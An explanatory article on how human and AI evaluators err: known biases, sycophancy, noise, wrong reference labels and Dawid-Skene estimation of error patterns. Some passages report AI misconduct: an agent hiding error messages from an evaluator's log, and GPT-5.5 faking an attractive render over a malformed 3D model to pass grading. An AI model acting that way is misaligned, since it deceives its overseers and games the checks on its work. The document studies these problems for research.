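# Known biases and new information in the errors of human and AI evaluators

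## What an evaluator's error consists of

In work on language models, an evaluator is a person or model that judges a model's output and labels it with a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two responses. Human evaluators are often crowd-workers. AI evaluators may be reward models, which learn from human or AI preferences to give responses numerical scores, or LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to grade or compare responses. All of them make mistakes, and researchers have traced some of these mistakes to specific, measurable causes, such as a preference for long answers. It is a separate question whether the remaining mistakes are random or contain useful information.

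Developers use the labels both to train models and to test them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides this training method (RLHF) into three steps. Developers collect judgements of a model's responses, fit a reward model that imitates the judgements, and adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses highly. The judgement is usually a choice between two responses. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the other.

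A model's test score depends on the labels its outputs receive. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI agents complete freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. Human evaluators judge this by comparing each result with a professional's work. A wrong label in a test distorts one score, but a reward model trained on a wrong label generalises from it, and Lambert warns that biases in preference data pass easily to the final model.

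Suppose an evaluator compares two responses to the question of which number is larger, 3.8 or 3.11. One response states that 3.8 is larger. The other begins "As we all know, in mathematics" and states that 3.11 is larger. The evaluator picks the second response, which is wrong. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) uses this pair to illustrate a bias towards length, since the wrong response is also the longer one. But the label alone doesn't establish that length was the cause. The evaluator may have misclicked, been persuaded by the assured opening, or been a programmer who read the numbers as software versions, where 3.11 does come after 3.8. A misclick is noise, and length and assurance are documented biases, but the programmer's habit does not appear on any list of known biases.

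### Noise and systematic error

Noise is the part of an evaluator's error that varies when the evaluator judges the same item again under the same conditions. Casper and colleagues model feedback as a function of the person giving it, the item and a random term, and noise is the random term's contribution. Systematic error recurs on the same items or kinds of item, so it is predictable in principle.

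The simplest way to tell bias from random variation is to ask an evaluator the same question twice. Lukassen and colleagues sent each judge 972 prompts twice, then sent altered versions, for example with a fake citation added to one response. To measure bias, they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on plain repetition from the share that changed after an alteration. On one set of questions, the LLM judge Claude Haiku 5.5 repeated 90.7% of its verdicts, so an alteration that flipped 9% of them would not have been evidence of bias.

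An evaluator can be consistent and still be biased. The same experiment covered eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Six of them repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on those questions, yet all eight showed a bias in at least three of twelve tests. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures the share of a model's total error that comes from inconsistency, which ranges from 0 if the model makes the same errors every time to 1 if all its errors are inconsistent.

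More data reduces noise but does little to reduce systematic error. *CyclicJudge* (2026) derives a formula for the variance of an average score from a panel of LLM judges. The noise terms all shrink as the number of prompts grows. The judge-bias term depends only on the number of judges, and it reaches zero when every judge in the pool takes part. But the formula measures each judge's bias relative to the pool's average, so it leaves out any bias that all the judges share.

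### The documented biases

A documented bias is a systematic error that researchers have already described and can measure by a stated feature of the item. Seven recur in the literature:

- Length: the evaluator favours the longer response even when it is no clearer or more accurate.
- Confident wording: the evaluator gives credit for an assured tone whether or not the claim deserves it.
- Position: the evaluator favours a response for its place, first or second, in the comparison.
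- Formatting: the evaluator favours headings, lists and other visual structure over the same content in plain text.
- Agreement with the user: the evaluator favours a response that matches what the user already believes. The corresponding behaviour in a model is called sycophancy.
- Self-preference: an LLM judge favours text that it wrote itself.
- Popularity: the evaluator favours the popular answer, in one of two senses explained below.

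These items overlap. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that LLM judges favour predictable text even when another author produced it, and their own text is usually predictable to them. Self-preference would then be closely related to popularity. A bias also varies in strength. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of human evaluation and found that people relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser, and so accepted well-formed wrong answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure as another condition that pushes annotators towards superficial features.

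A bias also doesn't cause an error every time it operates. An evaluator biased towards agreeing with users makes no mistake by agreeing with one who is right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, described 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrowed this explanation of sycophancy using three preference datasets, finding that the largest margins in favour of agreement often occur where agreement is appropriate.

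"Popularity" can mean two different things. In one sense, the evaluator follows the majority's stated view. Lukassen and colleagues test for this by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people believe the second response is better, so deleting that sentence removes the cue.

In the other sense, the evaluator favours what is familiar, even when nobody mentions a majority. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes judge models that choose commonly known text over a response that precisely meets the instruction. Evaluators can also favour common misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 of them, such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains, and found that both crowd-workers and a reward model sometimes chose a persuasive defence of the misconception over a correction.

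Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, put familiarity into an equation:

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r is the reward that response y to prompt x receives, r_true is its real usefulness, and ε is noise. The middle term represents familiarity. In it, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a base model, one trained only to continue text, assigns to the response, and α is the weight evaluators give to familiarity. Across 6,874 pairs of responses rated equally correct, the estimate of α was clearly above zero. Collecting more preference labels won't average this effect away, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out.

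Familiarity is the harder sense of popularity to correct for, because familiar answers are often right. Favoring them is a decent rule of thumb that fails on misconceptions, so a correction that removed all credit for familiarity would also remove some accuracy. The base model's probability is only a proxy for familiarity. It measures how ordinary the wording is, and a common debunking of a myth may be just as ordinary as the myth.

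### What the list leaves over

Residual error is the error left after accounting for a stated list of documented biases, so it is defined only relative to that list. The equation of Zhang and colleagues includes only one bias, familiarity, so any effect of length or tone that familiarity doesn't capture ends up in the noise term or the estimate of true usefulness.

The Center for AI Safety found a systematic error that none of the seven biases covers. It built an LLM judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned the judge on earlier models until its acceptance rate matched theirs. On two newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8% of projects, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. The Center attributes the gap to the need to open files in professional software to grade them properly, which current agents do badly. In one example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive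 bathroom render, while the actual 3D model was untextured and malformed. If someone now adds "looks good until someone opens the file" to the list of biases and finds a way to measure it, this error moves from the residual to the documented part, even though the judge hasn't changed.

The division can be made exact. Let E equal 1 when the evaluator's label differs from the reference label, the one that researchers take as correct, and 0 when the two agree. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use the same error indicator for language models that vote on true-or-false questions. Let Z be the full item: the prompt, both responses, their order, anything else the evaluator saw, and the reference label. Let X be the listed features, all of them computed from Z, such as whether the wrong response is the longer one. Then

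H(E) = I(E;X) + I(E;Z|X) + H(E|Z)

H stands for entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. For an evaluator who errs with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), in bits. It is 1 bit when the evaluator is wrong half the time, and 0 when the evaluator is always right or always wrong, because there is then no uncertainty. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "given".

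The documented bias, I(E;X), is the reduction in uncertainty about the error E from knowing the listed features X. The residual systematic error, I(E;Z|X), is the additional reduction from knowing the whole item Z. Noise, H(E|Z), is the uncertainty that remains once the whole item is known.

The formula can be derived in two steps. First, the uncertainty in E is the part that Z removes plus the part that remains once Z is known, so H(E) = I(E;Z) + H(E|Z). Second, because X is computed from Z, learning both gives the same information as learning Z alone, so the chain rule for mutual information gives I(E;Z) = I(E;X) + I(E;Z|X).

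In an invented example, an evaluator compares pairs of decimals. The wrong response is longer in half the pairs, and the numbers look like software versions in a quarter of them, independently of length. The evaluator's base error rate is 10%. A longer wrong response adds 20 percentage points, and version-like numbers add 40. The overall error rate is therefore 30%, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. If length is the only feature on the list, documented bias makes up about 4% of that entropy, residual systematic error 12% and noise 84%. The effect of version-like numbers looks modest in bits because individual labels remain uncertain even on those items. A small share of residual systematic error is therefore a poor reason to stop looking for undocumented biases.

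The listed features must compare the wrong response with the right one. A bias toward longer responses causes errors when the wrong response is longer and prevents them when the right one is. If X recorded only whether the left response is longer, and the right answer was equally often on either side, these effects would cancel, and I(E;X) could be zero despite a strong bias. Lukassen and colleagues found such opposing effects in typed decision models, which were biased against responses with added citations. Adding a citation to the worse response raised the median model's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.81, while adding one to the better response lowered it to 0.41.

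The decomposition accounts for X first, so it attributes to X any error that X and unlisted causes could both explain. If version-like numbers usually came with longer wrong responses, part of the programmer's habit would count as length bias. Anything not recorded in Z counts as noise, including the time pressure on an annotator or, when several people supply the labels, which of them was judging. The three terms are also hard to estimate from a limited number of labels.

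### Three questions about the remainder

The claim that an evaluator's errors contain information can mean three things. The first is that the residual error can be predicted, meaning that I(E;Z|X) is above zero, and the formula covers only this meaning. The second is that the residual error reflects knowledge of the right answer, so that the evaluator's judgement leans towards the truth in a way the listed biases don't explain. The third is that a model trained on the labels learns the residual error.

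The answers can differ. The programmer's errors, for example, are predictable because they cluster on version-like numbers. They reflect knowledge of software, which doesn't help in deciding which decimal is larger. A reward model trained on enough of these labels could well learn to score "3.11 is larger" highly.

Suppose the evaluator favours whichever response is on the left, and nobody listed position among the known biases. These errors are also predictable, and they involve no knowledge. But a reward model typically scores each response by itself, without information about which side it was on. If the developers shuffled the order, the bias affects the reward model only as noise.

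An evaluator's choices can also reflect knowledge when its individual errors can't be predicted. Suppose the wrong response is longer by the same amount in each of a hundred pairs, and the evaluator's preference for length, measured on pairs of equal quality, should lead it to choose wrongly in 80 of them. If it chooses wrongly in only 55, something led it to the right answer in the other 25 cases, even if nobody checking its choices can see a pattern in which 55 it got wrong. Whether a model trained on these labels learns to do the same depends on whether it can recognise what the evaluator recognised.

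A rough real-world parallel is the judge built by the Center for AI Safety, which accepted two to three times too many projects from the newer models but still ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But that ranking depends on all the judge's verdicts, so the correlation can't show whether the wrong ones contributed to it.

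## Deciding which labels count as errors

An evaluator's label is an error only relative to a reference label, so changing the reference changes which labels count as errors. The choice of reference also affects anything researchers later compute from it, such as an average score corrected for bias or a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each true class.

### Four sources of reference labels

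The most reliable standard for identifying errors is an answer that anyone can check. Since 3.8 is larger than 3.11, an evaluator who picks the response favouring 3.11 has made an error, whatever the reason. But many requests to language models, such as for a travel plan or a letter of condolence, have no answer to check, and an evaluator's habits on arithmetic may not carry over to them. A check also covers only part of a response's quality, so an evaluator who rejects a correct but unreadable explanation would count as wrong.

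Experts can judge work that has no answer key, but they cost more and they disagree. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of self-preference in LLM judges, uses the mean score of three specially trained raters as its reference and checks their work against 210 items labelled by a separate, more expert team. The check is useful, but it makes the second team's labels the final standard. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators compared images to produce an expert "ground truth" for aesthetic quality. Their agreement was only 0.373 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Merging their answers into one label hides this disagreement, and a model whose answer matched two of the five would count as wrong.

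Taking the majority label from a large panel averages out individual quirks. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of texts that people labelled for emotion, distinguishes how much annotators agree from how reliably their combined label would recur. It measures reliability by splitting the annotations randomly into halves, checking how often both halves give an item the same label, and repeating this 1,000 times. More annotations per item tend to raise reliability even if the annotators agree no better. A large panel's label can therefore be very stable and still be wrong if most members make the same mistake, as might happen if a panel of programmers chose 3.11 as the larger number every time.

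Giving the same evaluator more time or information changes the conditions but not the evaluator's standards. This would suit the freelance projects in the Center for AI Safety's test, where opening a file can reverse a verdict based on an attractive image. However, every item has to be judged twice, and someone has to decide which conditions are better. Longer deliberation also isn't always a good sign. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracks how people read pairs of responses. Annotators who agreed with each other re-read more, but those who disagreed went back and forth between the responses more, probably because they were undecided.

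### Judging the same item twice

When evaluators report their own preferences, only they can determine the correct label. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examines whether people prefer chatbot responses tailored using memories of their earlier conversations. Each participant's choice is the reference, so an LLM judge that matched 59.6% of clear preferences was wrong about the rest.

People don't always make the same choice twice. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of them (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

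If every pair were equally hard, a repeat rate of 68% would mean that each person made their usual choice 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. (This counts a change to "about the same" as a switch.) One label in five would then differ from the person's usual preference, and a judge that predicted the usual preference would be marked wrong on those labels. The researchers kept only the "much better" pairs for their tests, which made the reference labels more consistent but removed the close calls.

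Repeated judgements can also put a number on systematic error. Let q be the probability that an evaluator errs on a particular item, and let e, the error rate, be the average of q over all items. If the two judgements are independent, the evaluator errs both times with probability q². Averaging over items gives

share of items wrong twice = e² + Var(q)

Var(q), the variance of q, measures how much the chance of error differs between items. It would be zero if errors were equally likely on every item.

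The invented evaluator of decimals had a chance of error that ranged from 10% to 70% depending on the pair. If it judged each pair twice, it would be wrong both times on 13% of pairs, compared with 9% if its overall error rate of 30% applied to every pair. The extra 4 percentage points show systematic error, and they can be found without a list of biases.

The calculation goes wrong if evaluators remember their first answers, because they then look more consistent than they are. It also requires the same conditions both times. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated the same pairs again after a long delay and with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. If the ratings had changed more, it would have been unclear whether noise or the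 reversed order was responsible.

Repeating the question also can't show whether the evaluator or the answer key is wrong. A programmer who picks 3.11 every time disagrees with the key as consistently as an evaluator who is right every time but is graded against a wrong key.

### Mistakes in the reference

Wrong answer keys are common enough to change results. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could tell if a sentence supports a thesis, opposes it or makes no argument, using crowd-workers' labels as the answer key. For one topic, the minimum wage, the researchers took a sample of 200 sentences and re-examined those on which o3-mini or GPT-4o disagreed with the crowd-workers. There were 46 such sentences, including 20 on which both models disagreed with the crowd-workers.

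| | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the annotators | 35 | 31 |
| Annotators wrong, model right | 10 | 13 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Model wrong, annotators right | 21 | 17 |
| Accuracy by the original labels | 82.5% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy after the review | 87.5% | 91% |

Annotator mistakes accounted for 42% of GPT-4o's apparent errors. GPT-4o benefited more from the review because it answered "no argument" more often, which tended to be right for sentences whose stance was unclear outside the original discussion.

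The higher accuracies are probably overestimates. As Pietroń and colleagues point out, nobody checked the sentences on which the models and the annotators agreed. Reviewing only the disagreements can lower a model's error count but can't raise it. If GPT-4o and the annotators were both wrong on 5% of the 169 sentences they agreed on, GPT-4o would have about eight more errors and its accuracy would drop to about 87%.

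Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, found similar mistakes in Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. They compared its labels with the scores of eight reward models. All eight models scored the rejected response higher in 7% of the pairs, and at least five did so in another 19%. In one pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the label favoured a response that said to ask the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

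Three annotators then judged 160 of the pairs again. Where their majority and all eight models opposed the original label, 64% of the cases were plain mislabelling. Where the annotators disagreed among themselves, mislabelling explained only 2%. Almost all the other disagreements came from subjective questions, or from different ideas of what makes a response good and how good it has to be. The annotators could also answer that both responses were bad, whereas the original forced choice required a "correct" label even when the two were equally bad.

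Judging labels against eight reward models is still risky in research on bias. If all eight favour longer responses, a person who rightly prefers a short one will count as unreliable.

Mistakes in the reference are also the simplest explanation for errors that seem to reflect knowledge. When the reference is wrong and the evaluator is right, a label that reflects knowledge of the right answer is counted as an error. Researchers who find such a pattern should check the reference first.

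### Why behaviour can't separate wants from errors

More careful checking can usually settle a question of fact, but with preferences there may be nothing further to check. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observing someone's behaviour isn't enough to separate what they want from how they err.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, so any pair of p and R that satisfies p(R) = π is a possible explanation.

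Even if an observer knows the person's policy π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, the behaviour rules out no reward function. One possible planner ignores the reward function it is given and always produces π, so any reward function paired with that planner fits the behaviour exactly.

Three extreme explanations of a person's behaviour always predict the same actions as the sensible one, in which the person has ordinary goals and biases. The person may want nothing and act from fixed habit. They may be perfectly rational and want exactly what they do in every situation. Or they may choose the worst action every time and want the opposite of everything they do.

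Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the extreme ones, because they are about as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The extreme explanations need only the shortest program for the behaviour and a few extra lines.

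The sensible explanation must also specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, it must account for why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex is a conjecture. But even without it, a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite, because reversing both the goals and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

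Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs, not drawn from the behaviour, about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable. People make such assumptions whenever they judge that a friend has made a mistake.

Looking inside the evaluator may help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think from his confidence that he will win. An observer could tell which she wanted from the procedure that led her to call, if they knew what each step represented. Researchers can inspect an LLM judge's internal workings in a way they can't inspect a person's, but they still have to work out what the parts mean.

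### Is liking long answers a bias or a taste?

Suppose that responses A and B are equal in every respect except that A is longer by ΔL hundred words. A simple model of the evaluator's choice is

P(A chosen) = σ((t + b) ΔL)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The evaluator's taste, t, is how much they really value each extra hundred words. The bias, b, is the credit that they give to length by mistake.

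Only the sum of taste and bias, t + b, affects the choice. If the sum is 0.5, the evaluator picks the longer of two responses 62% of the time when they differ by 100 words. This rate fits an evaluator with a taste for length and no bias (t = 0.5, b = 0), one with a bias and no taste for length (t = 0, b = 0.5), or one who prefers shorter responses but is biased toward longer ones (t = −0.5, b = 1). More labels improve the estimate of the sum but don't help separate t from b. An experiment that pads a response with extra words also measures the sum, so researchers can attribute the effect to bias only if they assume that nobody could value the padding.

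The instructions for the decimals ask for the larger number, so a preference for length that leads an evaluator to choose 3.11 is a bias, even if the evaluator enjoys long answers. For a travel plan, researchers might point out the difference in length and ask the evaluator to reconsider. Treating the second answer as the real preference is also a normative assumption, because a persuasive researcher could talk people out of a sound preference as well as an unsound one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who argued for one answer to a puzzle about rational choice and sometimes changed participants' minds.

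### Adding the missing assumptions

The easiest solution is to assume part of the error model. Reward-model training commonly assumes that people's errors are random and become rarer as the difference in value between the responses grows. This sets b to zero, so any consistent preference for length is treated as a taste rather than an error. Researchers can instead assume a specific bias, but assuming the wrong one can make them misjudge what people value. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student puts too much weight on immediate pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

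With the right error model, an observer can learn more from errors than from correct choices. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole regardless of which of two rewards they value more, so their path doesn't reveal their preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer which one that is.

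Shah and colleagues tried to learn the errors from tasks with known goals. They simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, who moved around small grids containing rewards. On 7,000 grids, they trained a neural network to predict the person's moves from the rewards. They then kept the network fixed and, on 1,000 other grids, searched for the rewards that would make it predict the person's actual moves.

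The researchers scored the inferred rewards by how much true reward someone could collect by planning with them. Averaged over twelve kinds of simulated person, a neural network that learned the person's errors achieved 89.5% of the maximum. The same network achieved 79.7% when the researchers assumed random errors and 67.0% when they assumed none. A neural network only approximates planning, so for a perfectly rational person the learned model achieved about 87%, while an exact model achieved 98.1%. But the exact model achieved only 8.7% for a person whose choices were noisy.

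To apply the method to length, researchers would measure b on questions with checkable answers, where they can stipulate that t is zero, and subtract it from t + b on travel plans. This works only if the evaluator makes the same errors on both. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption very strong, because people may use different shortcuts for different tasks. For example, someone may well trust length more in a travel plan than in an answer to an arithmetic problem.

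Another option is to model what the evaluator believes and can see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an agent that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log that the evaluator reads. An evaluator who doesn't suspect this will prefer the clean log. Standard training then treats hiding the error as good behaviour, although the evaluator meant to reward something else. Their model makes the evaluator's score for a log o an average over what might have happened:

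score(o) = Σ B(s|o) G(s)

Here s is a possible course of events, G(s) is its value to the evaluator, and B(s|o) is the probability the evaluator assigns to s after seeing the log. Researchers who know B can infer G from the scores, apart from any change in G that cancels out in every average. For instance, if an installation succeeds and the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, researchers can infer only the average value of the two cases.

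In four small simulations, standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that took B into account found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the scores did not determine the answer. They also prove that when the scores do determine the answer, small errors in B cause only small errors in G.

Real evaluators don't hold probabilities over every course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore replaces these with beliefs about a few features. In one of its examples, an evaluator scores pieces of code and overlooks a security vulnerability in one of them. Suppose, with invented scores, that the evaluator gives this code 2 for being valid, but gives another valid piece −3 after noticing its vulnerability. A vulnerability is then worth −5 to the evaluator, so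 by the evaluator's own standards the first piece should also have got −3.

The wrong score became useful only because the researchers knew what the evaluator had missed and had a similar case in which it missed nothing. If the evaluator had never noticed a vulnerability, its scores could mean that it liked vulnerabilities.

A preference for length may work the same way. If an evaluator takes length as a sign of careful checking, the label reflects both the value they place on checking and a mistaken belief about how much was done. It is hard to find out what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal representations as a stand-in, perhaps after prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, but they haven't tested the idea.

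### Recording the reference

For each item, researchers should record the evaluator's label, the reference label, who or what supplied the reference, what information they had, and whether they could declare a tie. Where there is no checkable answer, researchers should also record the assumption that makes the label an error, such as "extra length has no value in itself". They should also measure how the list of errors changes under another reference.

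Researchers should then draw a random sample that includes both agreements and disagreements, label it again using a second reference, and report how many errors this removes and how many it adds. For GPT-4o on the minimum wage, they would report 31 errors according to the crowd-workers' labels, 13 removed on review, and an unknown number added.

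## Estimating each evaluator's pattern of errors

When researchers have reference labels, they can estimate an evaluator's confusion matrix by counting. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this for an LLM judge, using a small set of outputs whose correctness is known. The share of correct outputs that the judge accepts is its true positive rate, and the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts is its false positive rate. Since the judge rejects all other outputs, these two rates determine the whole matrix.

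Researchers often have labels from several evaluators but no reference. They can still estimate each evaluator's matrix, because evaluators who can tell the classes apart agree and disagree in patterns that guessing would rarely produce. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to measure errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response.

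### The Dawid-Skene model

Suppose that several evaluators label N items, each of which belongs to one of K classes. The model has three parts:

- The true class of each item, which nobody observes. Statisticians call such a variable latent.
- The class prior, π_k, which is the share of all items that belong to class k.
- A confusion matrix for each evaluator. Its entry θ_j(k,l) is the probability that evaluator j gives the label l to an item of true class k. Each row covers one true class and sums to 1.

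The model also assumes conditional independence: among items of the same true class, one evaluator's label gives no clue to another's. (This fails if, for example, the evaluators share a preference for long responses.) The probability of all the labels on item i, if its true class is k, is then a product over the evaluators:

P(labels of item i | class k) = Π_j θ_j(k, y_ij)

Here y_ij is the label that evaluator j gave to item i. An evaluator who skipped the item simply drops out of the product. Since nobody knows the true class, the model averages over the possibilities, and multiplying over the items gives the likelihood of the whole dataset:

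L = Π_i Σ_k π_k Π_j θ_j(k, y_ij)

The estimates of π and θ are the values that maximise L. We could find these values by counting if we knew the true classes, and we could calculate the probability of each true class with Bayes' theorem if we knew the matrices. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

The expectation step holds the matrices fixed and computes q_i(k), the probability that item i belongs to class k:

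q_i(k) = π_k Π_j θ_j(k, y_ij) / Σ_m π_m Π_j θ_j(m, y_ij)

The maximisation step holds these probabilities fixed and counts, letting each item contribute to every class in proportion to its probability:

π_k = (1/N) Σ_i q_i(k)

θ_j(k,l) = Σ_{i: y_ij = l} q_i(k) / Σ_i q_i(k)

The sum on top covers only the items that evaluator j labelled l, and the sum below covers all the items that j labelled.

To see why this works, write w_i(k) for the top line of the expectation step. The log of the likelihood is the sum over items of log Σ_k w_i(k). For any probabilities q_i(k) that sum to 1, Jensen's inequality gives

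log Σ_k w_i(k) ≥ Σ_k q_i(k) log [w_i(k) / q_i(k)]

The expectation step sets q_i(k) proportional to w_i(k), which makes the two sides equal. The maximisation step then maximises the right-hand side. For one row of one matrix, that means maximising Σ_l c_l log θ_j(k,l), where c_l is the weighted count of label l. Because the row must sum to 1, the maximum is reached when each entry is proportional to its count. Neither step can lower the likelihood, so repeating them, a procedure Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", converges towards a maximum, though possibly only a local one.

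### An example with three evaluators

Suppose evaluators A, B and C each judge whether 200 responses are correct (1) or incorrect (0). Half the responses are correct. A and B are right 90% of the time and C is right 10% of the time, for both correct and incorrect responses. The researchers see only the votes.

In this invented dataset, 73 responses receive the votes 1, 1, 0 from A, B and C, and another 73 receive 0, 0, 1. Each of the other six patterns occurs nine times. The accuracies above would produce these counts on average. The table shows the four patterns in which most evaluators vote "correct"; the other four reverse every vote and have the same counts.

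| Votes of A, B, C | Responses | Starting probability of "correct" | After one round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 73 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Each response's starting probability is the share of evaluators who voted "correct", as in *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010). These probabilities sum to 100 over the 200 responses, so the first estimate of the class prior is 0.5.

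The researchers then estimate each evaluator's sensitivity, which is the probability of accepting a correct response. A accepted the responses with votes 1,1,0; 1,1,1; 1,0,1; and 1,0,0. Their starting probabilities sum to 73 × 2/3 + 9 × 1 + 9 × 2/3 + 9 × 1/3 = 66.7, so A's sensitivity is 66.7/100, or 0.667. The same calculation gives 0.667 for B and 0.453 for C. Because the data are symmetrical, each evaluator's specificity, the probability of rejecting an incorrect response, equals the sensitivity.

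The expectation step completes the round. For a response with the votes 1, 0, 1:

If correct: 0.5 × 0.667 × 0.333 × 0.453 = 0.0504

If incorrect: 0.5 × 0.333 × 0.667 × 0.547 = 0.0607

The probability that the response is correct is therefore 0.0504 / (0.0504 + 0.0607) = 0.45. After one round, the model's estimate already goes against the two-to-one majority. By the fourth round, the estimated sensitivities are 0.896 for A and B and 0.109 for C, and they converge to 0.9 and 0.1.

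Majority voting labels 82.8% of the responses correctly, and using the model's final probabilities raises this to 97.2%. The model also gives a response a lower probability of being correct when all the evaluators label it "correct" than when all but C do.

### Evaluators who are reliably wrong

A and B could reach only 90% accuracy without C, since they would have to guess whenever they disagreed. C's votes raise this to 97.2%, as would the votes of a third evaluator with 90% accuracy.

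The same result follows from information theory. With balanced classes, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a response is correct. After C votes, one class has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The vote therefore provides 0.53 bits of information, the same as a vote from A. The only difference is that researchers must reverse C's votes, which requires knowing C's confusion matrix. If they thought C was equally likely to have an accuracy of 10% or 90%, a single vote from C would give them no information about whether the response is correct.

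Raykar and colleagues show that the model amounts to a weighted vote, in which an evaluator with sensitivity α and specificity β has the weight

log [α / (1 − α)] + log [β / (1 − β)]

This is 4.4 for A and −4.4 for C. It is zero when α + β = 1, which means the evaluator's labels don't depend on the true class. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) defines such an evaluator as a spammer. An evaluator who accepts everything has α = 1 and β = 0. If 90% of the responses are correct, this evaluator is right 90% of the time but provides no information. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how informative an evaluator's labels are.

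Few evaluators are wrong 90% of the time, but an evaluator that chooses among many classes can be reliably wrong about one of them. *BayesPath* (Wong, Xu et al., 2026) studies a system that diagnoses cancer from microscope slides. An image model describes several regions of a slide, and each description counts as a vote for one diagnosis. The model often mistakes ovarian cancer for lung cancer. Lung received 41% of the votes on ovarian slides and 14% of those on uterine slides, so a vote for lung is evidence for ovarian over uterine cancer.

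Wong and colleagues used EM to estimate the confusion matrix from unlabelled slides, starting from a separate model's guesses. The estimates correlated with the true confusions on other slides at 0.78 for cancer types and 0.75 for organs. The matrix helped most on slides where no view yielded the right answer, raising accuracy from 23% to 39% for cancer types, from 17% to 45% for organs, and from 14% to 32% for grades of prostate cancer. Across all slides, accuracy rose by only 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points.

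### What the labels can't settle

The votes in the example fit equally well if A and B are right 10% of the time, C is right 90% of the time, and every response the model labels correct is incorrect. Swapping the names of the classes, along with the matching rows of every matrix, never changes the likelihood. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of distinguishing a person's goals from the exact opposite goals has the same form.

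Researchers usually resolve this label swapping by assuming that most evaluators do better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fits the model to LLM judges' yes-or-no verdicts, chooses the version that agrees better with the majority vote. A few reference labels would also show which version is correct. Without such labels, the model can identify reliably wrong evaluators only when better ones outvote them.

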